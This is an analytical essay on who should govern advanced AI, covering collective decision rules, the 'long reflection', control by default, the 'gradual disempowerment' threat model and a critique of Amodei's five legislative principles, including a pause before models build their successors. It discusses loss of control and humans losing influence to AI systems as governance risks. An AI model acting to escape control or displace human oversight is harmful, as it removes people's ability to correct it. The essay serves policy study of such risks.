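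## Is it a fault to leave the collective question open, and what would answer it?

The collective question is which group, if any, may control advanced AI, by what rule and within what limits. Companies, states, groups of states and the public all have serious weaknesses as candidates. People may therefore reasonably reject control by one company before they know whom they would prefer, but somebody will make the decisions in the meantime.

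### Agreeing on who should not rule

People often agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that judges with different fundamental principles can still decide a case together if they give only a narrow explanation. For example, one judge may side with a newspaper because free speech helps voters, and another because people have a right to say what they think, and neither has to persuade the other. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability, and his Tanner lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea to democratic discussion.

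Rejecting control by one company may be an agreement of this kind. Suppose 100 legislators must choose between competing companies, a national project and an international body, and they rank the options as follows.

| Legislators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Companies | National project | International body |
| 30 | National project | International body | Companies |
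| 40 | International body | Companies | National project |

Companies beat the national project by 70 votes to 30, the national project beats the international body by 60 to 40, and the international body beats companies by 70 to 30. Every option loses to another, so the winner depends on which two options the 100 legislators compare first. Yet all 100 might support a law that stops one company from buying its rivals. If they insisted on choosing a controller first, they might end up with neither a controller nor the law.

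When the judges agree, they settle what happens to the newspaper, whereas the legislators have ruled out one outcome without settling who may approve the next training run.

People can also agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", while disagreeing about what it means in particular cases. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that such agreements are crucial to writing constitutions. OpenAI's call for "society" to set the limits on superintelligence is similarly abstract. But the US Constitution is precise about procedure. For example, overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each house of Congress, and ratifying an amendment takes three-quarters of the states. The framers could leave some principles vague because they also created a legislature and courts to settle later disputes. Statements about AI tend to set out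 principles without procedures like these.

### Keeping options open

Choosing a controller early could also make a mistake permanent, which is another reason to wait. Some philosophers have proposed that once people have greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe, they should hold a "long reflection" to work out what is valuable before committing to anything irreversible. Toby Ord has suggested that this might take centuries or more, and William MacAskill perhaps a million years.

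MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, which he sets out in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep many careers open. He doesn't want people to aim for one ideal society, because later generations have usually found earlier utopias abhorrent. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time isn't enough, since superintelligence would bring many at once and people would need a way to set priorities.

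On this view, a law that gave one company or world authority permanent control would be a mistake even if it looked like the best choice available. MacAskill's provisional list of conditions for a viatopia includes a wide range of possible futures and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that protect them. But somebody has to provide that stability, and they will have a lot of power.

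The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, makes a similar objection to the long reflection. He argues that many small changes can add up to one that is impractical to reverse, and that preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few particular disasters. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach such a period or sustain it. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that reducing the risk of catastrophe often conflicts with keeping moral options open, so people may be unable to do one and then the other.

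These objections show that even if people can put off deciding what the future is for, they can't put off the question of control, because they need to know who may hold power while everyone else is thinking. MacAskill himself warns against "defaulting to whatever emerges from market and geopolitical dynamics".

### Control by default

If nobody has chosen a rule when a new capability arrives, whoever holds the decision rights at that moment will decide what to do with it. In June 2026, Anthropic decided to release Fable 5, and three days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it. No law on advanced AI had assigned these decisions in advance, and each party used the powers it already had.

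However fast AI progresses, some form of control takes hold by default, because a company must either start a training run or not. Speed mostly affects how long that default lasts. If a dangerous capability developed over ten years, Americans could elect five Congresses and courts could correct some of the mistakes. If it developed over six months, Americans might not get to vote at all. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could fit a century of technological progress into a much shorter time. It also warns that people can't always leave the resulting decisions to later AI systems.

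Some evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic, reports that METR, the non-profit evaluator, found in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that AI's own work on AI research accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Legislation may well be slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that a law may be more likely under the new Democratic Congress but that President Trump can veto it.

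Slow progress also gives those who control AI by default time to influence the rule that might replace them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, it was an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic seems to regard its support as a mistake, but Bullock finds that explanation implausible. OpenAI's proposals raise a similar concern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's framework is far more detailed on how federal law would override state law than on the thresholds, measurements and assessors. If Congress enacted the override first, states could lose their powers before a replacement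 existed.

Whether it is better to wait depends on how likely the default is to become permanent. Suppose people have a 60% chance of choosing a good controller now, which would rise to 80% after ten years of experience. Suppose also that each year without a rule carries a 5% chance that some company or government takes permanent control and uses it badly. They would get through all ten years without this happening 60% of the time, so waiting would lead to a good controller 48% of the time, and choosing now would be better. If the annual risk were 2%, waiting would be better because it would succeed 65% of the time. The two options are equally good at an annual risk of about 2.8%.

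This calculation assumes that the choice is final. A provisional rule with an expiry date would let people learn from experience without leaving the decisions to whoever happens to be making them. The rule would have to stop those given temporary control from making it permanent, which is a good reason to choose those who can't change the expiry date.

It is therefore reasonable to leave open who should control superintelligence in 2100, but not who may approve next year's training runs. Pichai was answering an interviewer's question, which doesn't call for a detailed plan of governance. A company that proposes a law should be much more precise, particularly if it will keep making the decisions until a law passes.

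### Losing influence with no one in charge

The idea of control by default still assumes that somebody is in control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over society even if AI improved gradually and no person or AI system tried to seize power.

They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly serve people: people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting a company or going on strike, and the systems depend on human work. In the United States, pay for labour amounts to about 60% of GDP and consumer spending to about 70%. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to give them some reason to cooperate. People easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because every society so far has had it.

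AI could remove the leverage workers have over a government that depends on their taxes. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from workers and 20% from companies that run AI. A general strike that halves what workers pay would cost it 40% of its revenue. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it only 10%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

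Each step towards this outcome might look sensible. A company that insists on human decisions falls behind one that lets AI decide, and armies and ministries face the same pressure. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Oversight would also get harder. If AI systems made 10,000 decisions a day and each took six minutes to review, a board of 12 people working eight-hour days could check fewer than one in ten.

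A parliament could hold every decision right in law and do little more than approve options it didn't understand. Neither singular nor collective control describes this situation, because there would be no usurper to remove and the AI systems would not need to have agreed on anything. It could happen under any of the proposed holders, including a well-designed international body.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this story leaves out conflict. He says Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that worsens the decline but not feedback that would slow or reverse it. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and that they may do so before AI has displaced them because they expect it to. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

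Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They think this would be difficult because companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Both sides could be right at different times, since a threat to strike has force only while employers need the workers. Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable, provided people resist early.

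Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would respond with checks and balances among people, the state, companies and AI systems. This might help, but if one AI system checks another, somebody still has to understand the results well enough to act on them.

### Seven things a full answer must specify

A proposal for collective control is complete only if it settles seven matters:

1. Which decisions the group makes. A body that can stop a training run does not also need a say over prices or profits.
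2. Who belongs to the group, and who chooses them.
3. What voting rule it uses, since the same members can end up with one country in charge or with a veto for everybody.
4. Who enforces its decisions against someone who ignores them.
5. What the group itself may never do, even if every member agrees, such as secretly training a model to be loyal to its own leaders.
6. How people can remove those who hold the power, including when they refuse to leave.
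7. What happens in an emergency, including who may act before the group can meet and when their powers expire.

A weak answer to one of these can undo a good answer to another. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president issue emergency decrees and let parliament cancel them, but it also let the president dissolve parliament. In July 1930 parliament cancelled a set of decrees, and President Hindenburg then dissolved parliament and reissued them.

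### Amodei's five principles for legislation

The November essay by Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is a good test for this list because he wants Congress to turn it into law. He calls it an early outline and still opposes a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) describe the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

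1. Companies assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, not just when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with the power to block both release and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access close to that of employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
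4. Companies wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Authorised bodies can stop the training or use of a model if its safety and security have not kept up with its capabilities.

The waiting period, the newest idea, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks today's AI can't do this but may be able to soon. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Safety work would have a narrow exemption. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

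The 60-day wait would slow fast progress much more than slow progress. If each model could build the next in 10 days, there would be about 36 generations a year. The wait would make each generation take 70 days, leaving about five a year. If each generation took 300 days, the wait would make it only a fifth longer. Companies could also keep using older models for research during the wait.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits are still too short and would let progress accelerate dramatically. His concern has some basis, because five generations a year could be dangerous if each were a big improvement. Much would also depend on how the law defined "significantly more capable". If it set the line at a 20% improvement over the previous model, on some agreed measure, a company could release four models in a row, each 19% better than the last,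 and double its models' capability without ever having to wait. Congress could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that had completed a wait.

The table applies the seven points to the five principles as these accounts describe them.

| Point | What the principles provide | What a law would still need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Training, internal use, release, and when a model may help to build its successor | Who may use a model and for what, and who gets the gains, if the law is to cover these at all |
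| Members | A government agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Which agency, who appoints its leaders and who licenses the testers |
| Voting rule | None | Whether one official decides or a commission votes, and by what majority |
| Enforcement | The power to block training and release | How to reach developers in other countries, beyond export controls |
| Things the group may never do | None for the agency | A ban on using its powers for political or commercial ends |
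| Removal | Elections for Congress and the president | Who can dismiss the agency's leaders or an evaluator, and for what reasons |
| Emergencies | Disclosure of incidents, orders to stop, and longer waits | Who may act first, how quickly, and when an order expires |

The principles are strongest on which decisions the law would cover and how the government would enforce them on American companies. Most of the gaps concern the regulator.

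### Who restrains the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never asks how to align the officials who could shut it down.

The principles largely support his claim, since all five put duties on companies or give powers to the people who check them. Other passages of the essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't change this much. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can go beyond, and he says complying with it should not protect a careless company from lawsuits. State laws would help if a federal agency were too friendly to the companies, but not if it were unfair to one of them.

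The complaint is less fair to Amodei's views as a whole. In June he wanted the government to block models only for specified risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June framework also included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one. Congress would need to write limits like these into the law itself for them to bind officials.

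The leading American companies are so close together that an agency with the power to extend the waiting period could decide which one led by making another wait an extra 90 days. An official could also offer to approve a model if its developer dropped its restrictions on surveillance. Such pressure is plausible, since a federal judge found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

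Congress could require the agency to treat comparable models alike, publish its reasons and let companies appeal quickly to a court. Congress would also have to decide whether a block stays in force during an appeal. If it does, a company blocked by mistake loses time it can't get back, but if the court suspends the block, the company may finish training a dangerous model before the judges rule. It seems better to keep the block in force when the possible harm is irreversible, as long as the court has a short deadline.

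Other critics fear that the regulator would be too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval, according to Common Dreams. Mowshowitz asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, since a company could write one that met the rules but revealed little. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, Punto Informatico reports, but Mowshowitz says that evaluators at AI companies get less access than "employee-like" suggests, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

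An agency that knows only what companies choose to show it can't judge their models well, however carefully Congress limits its powers. Congress could guard against both ignorance and overreach by giving the agency full access to the companies' evidence but little freedom to act without evidence. An order to stop a training run would then have to cite specific findings, which the company could challenge in court and other evaluators could check.
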